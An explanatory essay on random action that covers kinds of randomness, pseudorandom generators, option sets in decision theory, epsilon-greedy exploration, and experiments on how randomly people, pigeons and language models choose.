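# Whether an intelligent agent can usefully act at random, and how random actions, random goals and random exploration differ

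## What does it mean to act at random?

To act at random is to let chance decide what one does. A tourist might toss a coin to choose between two museums, or a doctor running a trial might use a table of random digits to decide which patients get the drug and which get the placebo. The philosopher Thomas Icard recounts in *Why Be Random?* (2019) that the best-known arguments for doing this come from three fields. Game theorists recommend randomizing so that an opponent cannot anticipate one's move. Statisticians randomize experiments so that the groups they compare do not differ in some hidden way. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, engineers add randomness to the program's choices so that it tries actions it would otherwise pass over.

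All three recommendations have critics. The economist Robert Aumann found it hard to accept that serious people would make important decisions by flipping a coin. Some also doubt that people can act at random at all without a coin or some other device. Icard traces this doubt back at least to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach in 1949.

### Random over what?

The word "random" is incomplete without a probability distribution. In *The Art of Computer Programming*, a standard reference on algorithms, Knuth asks whether 2 is a random number and answers that, in a sense, there is no such thing as a random number. We can speak only of numbers drawn independently from a specified distribution, which gives the probability of each value or range of values. When nobody specifies a distribution, people generally assume the uniform one, in which every member of a finite set is equally probable.

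That assumption does no harm with dice, but it causes trouble when one can describe the same possibilities in several ways. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand gave the classic example in 1889. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer is 1/3 if one joins two random points on the circumference. It is 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius. It is 1/4 if one picks a random point inside the circle and makes it the chord's midpoint. Each procedure is uniform over something different, and the phrase "a random chord" doesn't specify which procedure to use.

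For actions, too, we must specify a set and a distribution. An option is a course of action as the agent represents it when choosing, such as "take the bus". Many different sequences of physical movements would count as taking the bus. The option set contains the options the agent compares or draws from in a given choice. The base distribution gives the probability of each option when the agent leaves the choice to chance.

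A visitor with a free day in an unfamiliar city might decide to spend it at random. If she did this by sending each of her muscles a random command several times a second, she would twitch, lose her balance and probably never leave the hotel.

She could instead choose her turns at random, picking one of the four streets at each corner, including the one she just came from. She now walks normally but does not get far, because her typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of blocks she walks. After 100 blocks, she is typically about 10 blocks from where she started. Each turn is a random action, a single step chosen by chance from the actions available at that moment.

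Or she could draw a destination at random, say the old harbor, and then get there by map and tram as efficiently as any commuter. She has a random goal but pursues it competently, so someone who met her on the tram would see nothing random about her.

Finally, she could choose at random what to want from the day, such as seeing as much as possible, spending as little as possible, meeting people, or resting. That goal gives her a standard for ranking every way the day might go, and she plans the whole day by it. If she draws a complete ranking of outcomes at random, she has a random utility function, which assigns each outcome a number measuring how good she considers it.

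The base distribution can change her day as much as the set does. Suppose her guidebook lists 20 sights: 12 museums, four parks, three markets and the harbor. If every entry is equally likely, she has a 60% chance of a museum and a 5% chance of the harbor. If she first draws one of the four kinds of sight and then an entry of that kind, both chances are 25%. If she drops a pin on a map with her eyes shut, she will most likely end up on a residential street that no guidebook lists. She could truthfully describe any of these methods as "going somewhere at random".

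### Physical chance, pseudorandom numbers and unpredictability

People also use "random" for three kinds of source. One is physical chance, a probability that belongs to a process in the world and does not depend on what anyone knows. The best candidates come from quantum mechanics. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness*, a physicist prepares a particle with a definite spin along one axis and measures its spin along another. Each of the two results has probability 0.5, and on the orthodox account no earlier fact about the particle determines which one will occur. Supporters of the many-worlds interpretation dispute that this involves any basic chance.

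Chance in this sense describes how a result came about. A tossed coin lands heads by chance and a coin placed heads up does not, though the two look the same afterwards. Whether the result is disordered is a separate matter. Icard, writing in *Stanford Magazine*, describes a mathematical theory in which an object is random to the extent that it has no short description. A fair coin can land heads a hundred times in a row, which is a highly ordered sequence, and a process with no chance in it can produce a disordered one.

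Pseudorandom numbers are a common example of disorder without chance. A deterministic program computes each number from the one before, so the same starting value, or seed, always gives the same sequence. In about 1946, John von Neumann proposed an early method, which was to square the last number and keep the middle digits. Starting from 5772156649, this gives 7923805949. The numbers look haphazard, but a chaotic-looking procedure doesn't guarantee well-spread results. Knuth reports that von Neumann's method easily gets stuck repeating a few numbers. When G. E. Forsythe tried it on 16 four-digit starting values, 12 of them ended up repeating 6100, 2100, 4100, 8100 forever. In 1959, Knuth wrote a deliberately bewildering generator, in which the digits of the current number determined which step came next. When he first ran it, it almost immediately reached 6065038420 and kept repeating that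 number.

The remaining sense is unpredictability to a particular observer. Eagle (2005), in *Randomness is Unpredictability*, argues that randomness is this kind of unpredictability. On his account, an event is random for a predictor if, on the best theory suited to that predictor, knowing the present state of things does not change the event's probability. In an example he takes from the statistician R. A. Fisher, a woman claims that she can taste whether the milk went into the cup before the tea. The experimenters give her eight cups, four of each kind. The order must be random to her but not to the experimenters, who need to know it to score her answers.

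Eagle does not think an event is random just because one person cannot predict it. A weak chess player cannot foresee a master's moves, yet the moves are not random, because the master can predict them and both players belong to one community that shares its theories. That seems right for most scientific uses. But when an agent wants to hide a plan from one opponent, only that opponent's ability to predict it matters, and Eagle accepts this when he discusses games and sampling.

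A recent discovery in cryptography involves all three senses of "random". In 2000 the United States adopted a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects used in digital signatures, whose definitions included unexplained seed numbers from the National Security Agency. Outsiders could find no pattern in the seeds for a quarter of a century, and some people suspected that the agency had picked them to plant a weakness. The most popular story was that an employee had derived them from a joke sentence. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) traced them to computer clock times. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed the finding by rewriting the procedure, which starts an ordinary pseudorandom generator from the clock. Anyone can now regenerate the seeds. The seed of the curve P-256, for instance, is the 1,842nd candidate after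 a start at 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997.

The seeds had to be free of deliberate design, but they did not have to be unpredictable, since they were public anyway. Valsorda calculates that someone cheating within this procedure would have had barely 30 bits of freedom, or about a billion alternatives, whereas the attack critics had imagined required 70 bits.

So which kind of randomness does an agent need? It depends on the purpose:

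- To break a tie between two equally good cafés, the visitor needs no randomness. Always taking the one on the left works just as well.
- A sample or an experiment needs a draw that has no correlation with the traits under study. If the last digit of the minute of birth has nothing to do with income, a researcher can survey everyone whose digit is 7, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and chance plays no part in the selection.
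- For simulations and most learning programs, good pseudorandom numbers are enough. They even have an advantage over physical devices, since a programmer looking for an error can repeat a run exactly.
- Against an opponent, the draw has to be unpredictable to that opponent. American Scientist's *Randomness as a Resource* has the example of a program that searches a list. If the order of search is fixed, an adversary can put the target in the last place. If the order is random, the program can expect to find it after going through half the list.
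- Secret keys have to withstand anyone with a computer. Pseudorandom methods can serve here if no feasible computation can predict their output, though Icard notes that the existence of such methods depends on conjectures in complexity theory. The strongest ciphers require a random key as long as the message. A program cannot stretch a short seed into such a key, because there would be only as many possible keys as seeds, so the key has to come from a physical source.

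An agent that randomizes therefore needs physical chance only in special cases. Usually, it is enough that its choices follow a suitable distribution and that no observer can predict them.

### Comparing options

To judge whether a draw was worth making, one needs a way to compare it with a deliberate choice. The usual measure is expected utility. The agent assigns a probability p(s) to each state s that the world might be in, and a utility U(a, s) to the result of taking option a in that state. The expected utility of the option is the average of these utilities, weighted by the probabilities:

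EU(a) = Σₛ p(s) × U(a, s)

Icard describes a driver who comes to a stop sign at an empty intersection and would like to drive straight through. The driver puts the chance of a hidden patrol officer at 0.1. A ticket has a utility of −20, stopping has a utility of −1.1 because of the wear on the car, and driving through without a ticket has a utility of 0. Driving through therefore has an expected utility of 0.1 × (−20) + 0.9 × 0 = −2. Stopping gives −1.1 whether or not an officer is there, so the driver should stop.

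With a chance device such as a coin, the driver can choose any probability mixture of the two options in the set A, as well as either option itself. Icard writes this larger set as Δ(A). Tossing a fair coin to decide has an expected utility of −1.55, halfway between those of the two options. The standard argument against randomizing starts from this averaging.

A policy is a rule that sets what the agent does in each situation, or the probability of each action it might take. "Always stop" is a policy, and so is "at each sign, drive through with probability 0.1". The visitor's "draw a street at every corner" is a policy too. She adopts it once, quite possibly after careful thought, and then acts at random all day by following it.

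Policies matter most when an agent can learn as it acts. Exploitation means using what one knows to get a good result now, while exploration means acting to learn something that may improve later choices. Someone who has found a good dish at a restaurant can exploit that knowledge by ordering it again, or explore by ordering something unfamiliar, which may be worse tonight. She has little reason to explore on her last evening in town. Exploration does not have to involve chance, since she could order each dish on the menu in turn.

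The simplest way to explore by chance is the epsilon-greedy rule. With a small probability, epsilon, the agent takes a random action, and otherwise it takes the action that looks best so far. With five dishes, an epsilon of 0.1 and a uniform draw over the whole menu, the diner orders her current favorite 92% of the time and each of the others 2% of the time. *Exploration and Exploitation*, a section of a textbook on artificial intelligence, criticizes the rule for giving a dish that was nearly as good as the favorite no more trials than one that was awful. Choosing at random every time would be worse, because the diner would never use what she had learned. In a large environment, such an agent could also take a very long time to reach the parts worth knowing about.

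### The claim that nobody can act at random

Some people argue that a reasoner cannot literally act at random, because whatever it chooses is already an abstract option taken from a short list. Suppose the visitor tells herself to do something completely random. She thinks of boarding the next tram, following a stray dog, or walking into a grand hotel and asking for the manager, and she rolls a die to pick one. Even if the die is fair, the three ideas came from her memory and her sense of what one can do in a city, and almost none of the other things her body could have done that morning occurred to her.

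A person can clearly act at random when choosing among three excursions she has already thought of. It is much less clear that she can act at random over all her possible movements, and if her muscles did fire at random, one might hesitate to call the result an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that idle, unnoticed finger movements that release a candy wrapper are action "in some fairly weak sense", but much human action involves more, commonly a goal that the person has adopted after assessing the options.

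The other question is whether acting at random is useful. The visitor would gain nothing by making random movements on the hotel steps. Choosing a destination at random from the guidebook might take her to a district she would never have picked, and she might like it, but she could also ask the receptionist for a suggestion.

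## Can a reasoner act at random, or only pick from options it already has in mind?

The claim that nobody can literally act at random rests on an argument that one can set out in steps:

1. When a reasoner makes a choice, it selects from options that it represents to itself.
2. Each representation leaves out most of the physical detail of the act.
3. A reasoner represents only a few options at a time.
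4. Its knowledge and habits determine which few.
5. So a coin flip randomizes only over what knowledge and habit have already filtered.

On a modest reading, this means that random choices usually range over a small, familiar set, as when the visitor rolls a die to pick one of three excursions she has thought of. The five steps don't establish the stronger conclusion some people want, that a reasoner cannot act at random over anything wider. That would also require ruling out every method of choosing at random that could select an option she hasn't already thought of.

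### What counts as an option

Decision theorists need to know what an option is, because the advice to choose the option with the highest expected utility is useless until someone has identified the options. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, imagines a walker who wonders whether to try a berry from a shrub. It is a blueberry, but for all she knows it could be a poisonous tutsan berry. If she puts the chance of poison at 0.1, and gives a blueberry a utility of 1 and poisoning a utility of −50, then eating a berry from the shrub has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−50) = −4.1, so she should leave it alone. If we described the same option as "eat a blueberry", the calculation would ignore the danger and give 1. "Eat something" is too vague, since it could mean eating the berry or a cracker from her bag.

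An option therefore has to leave out whatever the agent doesn't know about her act but still distinguish that act from everything else she could do. Schwarz thinks these requirements conflict when an agent has fine control over her body. He uses the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's example of a marksman who adjusts his posture to the wind and the rifle. In effect, the marksman is choosing among thousands of combinations of torque in his joints. Schwarz doesn't think the marksman chooses only to aim and leaves the rest to his nervous system, because he has voluntary control over where he points the rifle, and his goals and information explain why he points it there.

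If that is right, a reasoner can have thousands of options at once. But the marksman cannot tell them apart in thought. As Schwarz notes, if someone offered him a prize for deciding on one exact combination of torques, he would not know how to win it. For the same reason, he could not number the combinations and toss coins to choose among them, even though he can vary his aim finely when he has a target.

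Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, divides options as finely as possible. On his account, an option assigns a precise movement, over the next short interval, to every muscle and mental faculty that the agent consciously controls. Setting off for Damascus left foot first is a different option from setting off right foot first. An agent with only 30 muscles, each of which she could tense or relax, would have 2³⁰ options, or more than a billion. Koon accepts that nobody could list them all.

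Koon reaches this view by rejecting the philosopher Brian Hedden's claim that options are decisions. Hedden wanted an agent's options to depend only on her state of mind, so that she could always know what they were. Koon imagines an exact mental duplicate of you who is a microsecond away from being killed by a bus she hasn't seen. She has no time even to complete a decision, so she has no options. If options depended only on the mind, you would have none either. Koon concludes that options depend partly on the outside world, and that we then have little reason to deny that bodily movements can be options.

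Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, stays closer to Hedden and treats options as typically decisions that the agent is certain she can make. If someone has secretly strapped down Benny's arm, Benny can still decide to raise it. His nerves fire and his muscles tense, but the arm doesn't move. When an agent is unsure whether she can make the decision, Mullen treats her option as a counterfactual, a statement of what would happen if she took an action she may not take.

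In *Mental actions*, Carruthers doubts that decisions are things we do. He describes an experiment in which people watch a field of moving dots and press one key if the overall motion is to the right and another if it is to the left. Activity builds up in two noisy neural accumulators, one for each key, and the decision is the moment when one of them reaches a threshold. Carruthers calls this passive, since it takes no time and nobody controls it. His example leaves room for chance in ordinary choices, because when the two accumulators are close, noise could determine which reaches the threshold first, though the choice would still be between the two keys.

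The argument against random action looks strong if options are decisions such as "take the bus", but weak if they are combinations of muscle movements, because the agent then has billions of them. We don't have to settle which account is correct, because an agent that wants to randomize only has to consider which options a random draw could select.

### Whether a reasoner selects anything

These philosophers disagree about what an agent selects, but they all assume that it selects something. In *Two Paths from Logical Induction*, Vazquez Nuñez (2026) asks why intelligent agents think of themselves as choosing at all. Logical induction is a 2016 theory of how to assign probabilities to logical and mathematical statements that one hasn't had time to work out. It treats the probabilities as market prices and requires that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits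 at those prices while risking only a limited loss.

Such a reasoner also assigns probabilities to statements about itself. If we connect it to a motor, it can learn that some of its beliefs come true because it holds them. For example, its arm goes up whenever it believes that the arm will go up. Vazquez Nuñez proposes that these beliefs are what we mean by actions. On this view, the agent doesn't pick from a list of options. "Action" is a label for part of a process that may be entirely deterministic, and the sense of choosing may come from the agent's uncertainty about where its own reasoning will lead.

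Vazquez Nuñez acknowledges that, on this proposal, a logical inductor would lose its agency as it approached ideal rationality, because its beliefs settle down in the long run. The proposal is a plan for research, and the theory of choice it calls for does not exist yet.

Even if it succeeds, it will not make ordinary choices random, because an agent can be uncertain what it will do without having left anything to chance. In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz proposes telling a robot what each of its motor commands is likely to cause, but nothing about what causes the commands. Otherwise the robot might choose a command merely because that command would be evidence of a more pleasant past. To the robot, its choices would seem to enter the world from outside, but it would not regard them as random, because it would not represent them as the results of any chance process.

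### Choosing without a destination

The premise that options leave out most physical detail fits everyday cases well. Schwarz describes a diner who deliberates between pizza and pasta, but not about how to move his tongue when he orders, because the tongue movements don't affect which dish he should have and lower-level systems can handle them. If he tossed a coin, it would determine only the dish, and he would still rely on skill to pronounce its name.

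Even people who explore without a destination can have a definite aim at each step. Carruthers compares a wandering mind to someone walking aimlessly around an unfamiliar city. The walk as a whole has no goal, he says, but each turn is still an action. Gozli and Dolcini (2018), in *Reaching Into the Unknown*, explain how both can be true by arranging goals in a hierarchy, with bodily movements and single turns near the bottom and results such as getting home nearer the top. When you try a new route home from work, you still have definite lower-level goals, such as crossing this street or turning at that corner. Your higher-level goal may be as vague as finding something interesting on the way.

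Gozli and Dolcini reinterpret a study by Wen and colleagues in the same way. Participants controlled a moving dot on a screen. Some tried to hit a small square with it. Those in what the researchers called the "no-goal" condition moved it in any direction they wished. Gozli and Dolcini point out that even these participants were trying to control the dot.

So an exploratory act needs a definite lower goal, even if it serves no specific higher one. This fits the argument against random action, because the visitor who picks a street at random at every corner is choosing among acts she already knows how to perform, such as turning left, and she does not carry out the chosen act at random.

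### Which options come to mind

The premises about knowledge and habit are psychological, and experimenters have tested them. In *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013) observe that people thinking of options don't try to list everything they could do, such as standing on their heads, buying seven cans of tomatoes or buying eight. TheScienceBreaker's *By default people treat immoral actions as impossible* describes a traveler who needs to get to the airport when her car isn't working. She thinks at once of a friend, a taxi or public transport, but probably not of trading the car for a ride or levitating.

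Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) reviewed research across the cognitive sciences in *How we know what not to think* and found that the actions people consider by default are both likely to occur and generally valuable. Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021), in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, ran nine experiments with 3,972 US residents to find out how such actions come to mind. They suspected that actions come to mind because they have worked well in the past, and that people consider the present situation mainly when choosing among them.

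In one experiment, participants imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, had seeds or needed much chewing. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner, and then listed up to eight foods that had come to mind, including any they had rejected at once. They also rated how much they liked each food in general and how well it suited the doctor's orders. The researchers analyzed answers from 185 people. Of the foods that came to mind, 66% scored above the midpoint for general liking and 13% below it. For suitability, 49% scored above the midpoint and 33% below. General liking was about three times as strong a predictor as suitability of whether a food would come to mind. People typically reported considering two to four foods.

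These figures depend on what people remembered afterward. The researchers also had to infer how likely each food was to come to mind, because they could not see the foods nobody thought of. Still, it is telling that so many people began with dinners they liked but could not eat.

A simulation by Morris and colleagues shows why a mind might work like this. An agent has 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. It takes one unit to work out what an action is worth in the present situation, and 25 units to perform an action. If the agent evaluates every action, it picks the best one but has time to act only once. If it relies on habit alone, it can act 41 times, but often does something mediocre. When past value was an imperfect guide to present value, the agent did best if it evaluated between two and 12 actions. It always did much better when it selected the actions to evaluate by their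 past value than when it selected them at random.

In *What Comes to Mind?* (2018), Bear, Bensinger and colleagues studied only the first idea people have. In one of two experiments, they asked people for the first quantity that came to mind for everyday behaviors, such as the hours of television a person could watch in a day. The other used an invented hobby called "flubbing". They found that what comes to mind is a mixture of what people consider likely and what they consider good.

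*The Development of the "First Thing That Comes to Mind"* (2025) compared such first thoughts with people's predictions of what a random sample would contain. When the task had a positive focus, ideas about what was good affected first thoughts in every age group, but affected predictions only among six- and seven-year-olds. Older participants could apparently set those ideas aside when predicting a random sample. With a negative focus, neither effect appeared at any age. Other factors may also influence first thoughts. According to Nautilus' *Why Did That Come to Mind?*, Tracey Mills and Jonathan Phillips ran seven experiments with more than 2,000 people on categories such as zoo animals and vegetables, and found that what comes to mind is not simply what people encounter often or like.

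People's choices can still be random even though they consider few options and knowledge and habit influence which ones, because a random process can favor some results over others. In the model that Morris and colleagues propose, each action comes to mind with a probability proportional to its past value. If the brain works that way, a person who acts on her first idea is already acting at random, with a base distribution that favors what has worked before. The experiments do not show that it does, because a deterministic process that depends on many small influences could produce the same averages.

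### Drawing from every possible movement

An agent could try to avoid the filter by choosing at random from all the small movements its body can make, instead of from ideas, but Michael St Jules says this would in practice be equivalent to doing nothing. He makes the point in an April 2026 comment on his Effective Altruism Forum post *Better difference-making views*, which is about how to measure the difference a person makes. Such a measure needs a default to compare the person's actions with, and one candidate is the "random option", which means picking each of the n available options with probability 1/n. If the options are micro-actions, such as a small muscle contraction or a fraction of a second of thought, St Jules notes that almost every draw is uncoordinated noise and achieves nothing.

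That seems right for anything that takes many coordinated steps, since random steps mostly cancel each other out. But a standing person whose muscles contracted at random would fall over, which is worse than doing nothing. If her finger were resting on the switch that opens a floodgate, a single twitch could cause a flood.

The chance of choosing an action at random also depends on how many ways of performing it we count as separate options. Suppose someone can either press a button or leave it alone. If these are the two options, a uniform draw gives her a 1/2 chance of pressing it. If we count pressing with the left hand and pressing with the right hand separately, the chance rises to 2/3, and with ten ways of pressing it would be 10/11. St Jules, who credits the point to Derek Shiller, suggests dividing options in whatever way feels most natural, but admits that this may be fairly arbitrary.

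Programmers face the same decision. RTE, the operator of the French electricity grid, warns in its documentation that a random agent for a simulated power network is not equivalent to the software's own function for sampling actions, because the two draw actions in different ways.

### Letting a device choose

Even a coin toss between two familiar options can affect things that the person tossing it has not represented. Schwarz discusses a doctor, Jill, who has one drug that will cure her patient and another that will kill him. She doesn't know which is which, so "give the cure" is not among her options. She should use neither, because a third drug would safely relieve the symptoms. But if she tossed a fair coin between the two, her patient would have a 50% chance of getting the cure. Medical researchers rely on the same fact when they assign patients to treatments at random.

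A machine can act at random without having any options in mind. Schwarz describes a robot with wires running from its processor to its wheels and limbs, so that a current on the red wire normally raises the left arm. An engineer could connect a random number generator to the wires and make every possible signal equally likely at every moment. The robot would not need to represent "raise my arm" or "cross the room", and habits would not limit which signals its limbs and wheels received. Programmers often do something similar. Ray, a software library used in reinforcement learning, includes a random action selector that returns actions from whatever set the program has.

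A defender of the original claim can correctly reply that letting the generator drive the motors was itself an option that somebody had in mind and chose over a few alternatives. This would still be true if the robot did the wiring itself. But that choice does not make the movements that follow any less random. A tourist who tosses a coin to choose between two museums also decided to toss the coin, and we still say that chance picked the museum. If the decision to randomize had to be random as well, she would need another coin to decide whether to toss the first one, and so on without end. The reply explains how chance came to select the robot's movements, but the question was whether it could select among all of them.

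The defender could argue more convincingly that the movements are not the robot's own actions. Schwarz contrasts reaching a junction on a hike, where your beliefs and desires affect which path you take, with falling out of a helicopter, where you can do nothing about the fall. Once the generator is in control, the robot's goals and information have no effect on any single movement, though the robot may still be able to switch the generator off. The robot acted when it handed over control, but the movements since then are not its actions. This part of the claim seems correct. A reasoner can arrange for its body to move at random, and may have good reasons to, but it does not choose the individual movements.

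That defense fails when the device draws an option that the reasoner then carries out deliberately. The visitor could have a program pair one of 1,000 verbs with one of 10,000 nouns, giving ten million possible instructions that nobody has read through. If it prints "photograph lighthouses", she can look up the nearest lighthouse and take the train there with her camera. She needs to have only one option in mind, and only after the draw.

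Microsoft has published a simple agent of this kind for TextWorld, its software for text-based games. The agent picks at random from 15 commands that its programmers wrote, such as "north", "look" and "wait". When it picks "take", "drop", "eat" or "attack", it usually adds a random word of at least four letters from the text the game has just displayed. If that text mentions a staircase, the agent might try to eat it, an action no programmer had listed.

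The list still has limits. Microsoft's agent has no command for opening a door, so it can never open one. Somebody's knowledge shaped the list it draws from, just as somebody decided that a die should have six faces. But the device sets these limits, and it can allow far more options than the two to four that occur to a person choosing dinner.

A person without a randomizing device is in a weaker position because she has to draw at random in her head, from whatever comes to mind. How well people can do that is an empirical question.

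## How random are the choices of people, animals and language models?

A person could try to choose at random by imagining coin tosses, but people who imitate a coin usually produce too few long runs. A real coin tossed 300 times has about a 90% chance of landing the same way at least seven times in a row. In a 1960 experiment described in *Can People Behave "Randomly"?* (Neuringer, 1986), Bakan asked 70 undergraduates for the heads and tails they might expect from 300 tosses of a fair coin. The runs and triplets in their answers differed from chance.

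### Imitating a coin

Wagenaar (1972), in *Generation of Random Sequences by Human Subjects*, reviewed 15 experiments in which people tried to produce random sequences. The participants chose among two to 26 alternatives and got no feedback. Almost all the experimenters found systematic departures from randomness, and most found that people switched between alternatives too often. Only one, Ross, concluded that his participants were good at the task. He had asked them to stamp an X or an O on cards. Wagenaar suspects that they repeated themselves more than usual because keeping the same stamp was easier, which could have canceled out the usual tendency to switch too often.

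The experiments differed so much in speed, length and method of analysis that Wagenaar saw no way to combine their details into one theory. Randomness is also easier to disprove than to establish. Someone who recites the alphabet repeatedly uses every letter equally often, so she passes a test that only counts letters, but anyone who looks at pairs of letters can predict her perfectly.

People asked to produce random letters usually have no list in front of them. Wagenaar thought it plausible that they keep a small group of letters in mind, choose at random within it, and move to another group from time to time. This would explain why their letters so often follow alphabetical order. It would also mean that someone allowed to use all 26 letters chooses from only a few at a time, much as people choosing a dinner considered only two to four foods.

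A more recent model attributes the patterns to how the mind moves from one item to the next. Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum*, asked 20 people to name random heights of men or women in the United Kingdom. In one sequence, every height was supposed to be equally likely, and in the other, each was supposed to appear as often as it does in the population. The heights most people named clustered more around the middle when they were imitating the real population, though several people produced a bell-shaped spread both times.

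But each height depended on the one before it. The researchers compared every sequence with reshuffled copies of itself. Successive heights were about 10 cm apart on average, compared with 18 cm in the reshuffled copies. People also repeated a height less often (1.5% of the time instead of 4.3%) and changed direction less often (47% instead of 65%). So they chose heights from roughly the right distribution, but not independently.

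Castillo and colleagues explain this by local sampling, in which the mind starts each draw from the last item, considers one nearby, and moves there more readily if it is common. With momentum, it also tends to keep going in the same direction, so someone who has just said 165 and 170 might well say 176 next. Local-sampling models fit best for 14 of the 20 people when all heights were supposed to be equally likely, and for 15 when the heights were supposed to be realistic.

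They did worse in a second experiment, in which people learned a row of syllables and then recited them in random order. An older model fitted 19 of the 20 people best. It assumes that people use habitual rules to get from one item to the next, and change rules when the result starts to look too regular. Castillo and colleagues object that people could hardly have formed habits for syllables they had just learned. The objection is fair, but the momentum model still fits short lists poorly, because it repeats items more often than people do.

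Some of the apparent bias also depends on how it is measured. On average, a fair coin gives heads followed by heads as often as heads followed by tails. But pairs of heads cluster, because three heads in a row contain two pairs. Of the 16 possible sequences of four tosses, 11 contain heads followed by tails at least once, and only eight contain two heads in a row. Someone who has watched only short sequences will therefore have seen heads followed by tails in more of them. *A Re-Examination of “Bias” in Human Randomness Perception* reports two experiments in which the average frequency of each pattern in people's sequences differed markedly from chance, but the proportion of short windows containing each pattern was very close to chance. This may explain why people switch too often, though an opponent could exploit the habit whatever its cause.

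### Training and competition

Neuringer suspected that people fail at this task because they have never practiced it. He imagined a society whose members have heard violins only on the radio. None of them could play a concerto on request, but that would not mean they could never learn.

Neuringer had seven students press the keys 1 and 2 as randomly as they could, 6,000 times each. He compared their sequences with computer-generated ones on five statistics, such as the number of switches and the frequencies of pairs. Every student failed to match the computer on at least two. He then gave them feedback after each block of 100 presses, offered advice, and promised $15 to anyone who succeeded. After less than six hours of training on average, all seven matched the computer on all five statistics over 60 blocks in a row. Unlike most people in earlier experiments, they had at first switched too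 little. Neuringer thinks this may be because it is easy to hit the same key several times quickly, which recalls Ross's stamps.

Four high school students then trained on ten statistics. They passed his original test, but he noticed that too many of their blocks had extreme scores, such as a very high or very low number of runs. He added a stricter test and feedback about extreme scores, and the students learned to pass the new test too.

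Neuringer acknowledges that no set of tests can prove a sequence random. His students had also practiced on the same statistics he used to judge them, so another test might have exposed a pattern. Still, the statisticians Yule and Kendall wrote in 1950 that training could not remove people's tendency to depart from randomness, and these students removed much of it within a few weeks.

People also choose more randomly, without any training, when an opponent can profit from their patterns. Yuan and Tessler's *Generating Random Sequences For You* describes a 1992 experiment by Rapoport and Budescu that used matching pennies, a game in which two players each secretly choose heads or tails. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. In one condition, pairs of people played 150 rounds live. In another, they specified all 150 choices before the game began. In the third,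 people played no game and tried to imitate 150 tosses of a fair coin.

A fair coin should produce each of the four possible pairs of results 25% of the time, each of the eight triples 12.5%, and each of the 16 patterns of four 6.25%. The table gives the average difference from these figures in percentage points.

| Length of pattern | Live game | Choices made in advance | Imitating a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
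| Two | 1.50 | 0.43 | 4.35 |
| Three | 1.05 | 1.35 | 2.73 |
| Four | 0.87 | 1.59 | 1.74 |

People imitating a coin produced strict alternation more often than four identical results in a row. In live play, people's choices were about three times closer to chance on pairs and twice as close on patterns of four. Choosing in advance brought pairs closest to chance but helped very little with patterns of four.

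Yuan and Tessler think that live players try to predict each other. In their model, a player expects her opponent to make whichever choice would keep the opponent's recent moves looking random, and she responds to that choice while trying to keep her own moves from looking regular. If that is right, some of the disorder in her play comes from reacting to the other player rather than from a random process in her head. Reacting can't explain all of it, because people who chose in advance had no moves to react to and still did better than the imitators.

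Participants could win money in these games without playing randomly. Icard notes that a few did as well as a random player or better by following fairly simple fixed strategies, apparently because they had spotted regularities in their opponents' play.

### Pigeons and other animals

Because pigeons can't be told to choose at random, experimenters can reward them for variety instead. Icard describes a 1993 study by Machado in which pigeons pecked a left or right key. A bird's chance of getting food depended on how evenly its pecks covered all left-right patterns of a given length.

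When the length was one, a bird only had to use both keys equally often, and the pigeons learned to alternate between them (LRLR). When the length was two, they had to produce LL, LR, RL and RR equally often. The best fixed solution is to repeat LLRR, which the birds also learned, with slightly more difficulty.

For length three, the best fixed solution is to repeat LLLRLRRR, which contains each of the eight possible triples exactly once per cycle. None of the pigeons did this. Nearly all of them eventually pecked in sequences that a series of statistical tests could not distinguish from coin tosses. Repeating any shorter pattern would have left out at least one triple, whereas pecking at random covers all of them about equally in the long run and doesn't require the bird to remember its earlier pecks.

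In 1985, Page and Neuringer rewarded pigeons for producing many different sequences of eight pecks. The pigeons seemed to peck at random, although a bird with an excellent memory could have worked through the 256 possible sequences in order. When food comes just as often but doesn't depend on variety, pigeons keep repeating the same sequences.

As with Neuringer's students, the tests apply only to the finished sequence, so they can't rule out that a pigeon follows a complicated rule they miss. But a bird that couldn't learn an eight-peck pattern is unlikely to have learned a much more complicated one.

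Other animals have learned to vary what they do. Neuringer mentions rats that earned rewards for pressing two levers in a roughly random order, and dolphins that earned them for jumps and flips they had not done before. In one respect the dolphins did more than the pigeons, because they weren't choosing from a researcher's list. But novelty is different from randomness, because a dolphin that never repeats a jump is avoiding its past choices, and the result of a coin toss doesn't depend on earlier tosses. According to Konovalova and Pachur's *Taking Probabilistic Choice Seriously*, some species of songbird begin learning a song by making random attempts, which they adjust in response to feedback.

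### Language models

A language model's output is usually partly random. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and at the usual settings one is then picked using a pseudorandom number. The model can imitate a fair coin only if it gives "heads" and "tails" a probability of 0.5 each. If it gives "heads" a probability of 0.9, it will produce heads 90% of the time.

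Language models often fail to choose at random when asked to. *Flipping Against All Odds* tested several models on coin flips with a stated probability. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, report that it found the flips were biased and that the bias changed with the wording of the request. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that several models came close to a fair coin in one language and nearly always gave the same side in another. When models had to pick a whole number from −10 to 10, most of them strongly favored 3, 7, −3 and −7.

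Zhao and colleagues ran a larger test, asking 11 models for 1,000 numbers from each of 15 probability distributions. When asked for all 1,000 in a single reply, the typical model produced statistically acceptable numbers for one distribution, and the best model for six. When the researchers made a separate request for each number, ten of the models failed on every distribution, and the other passed on one.

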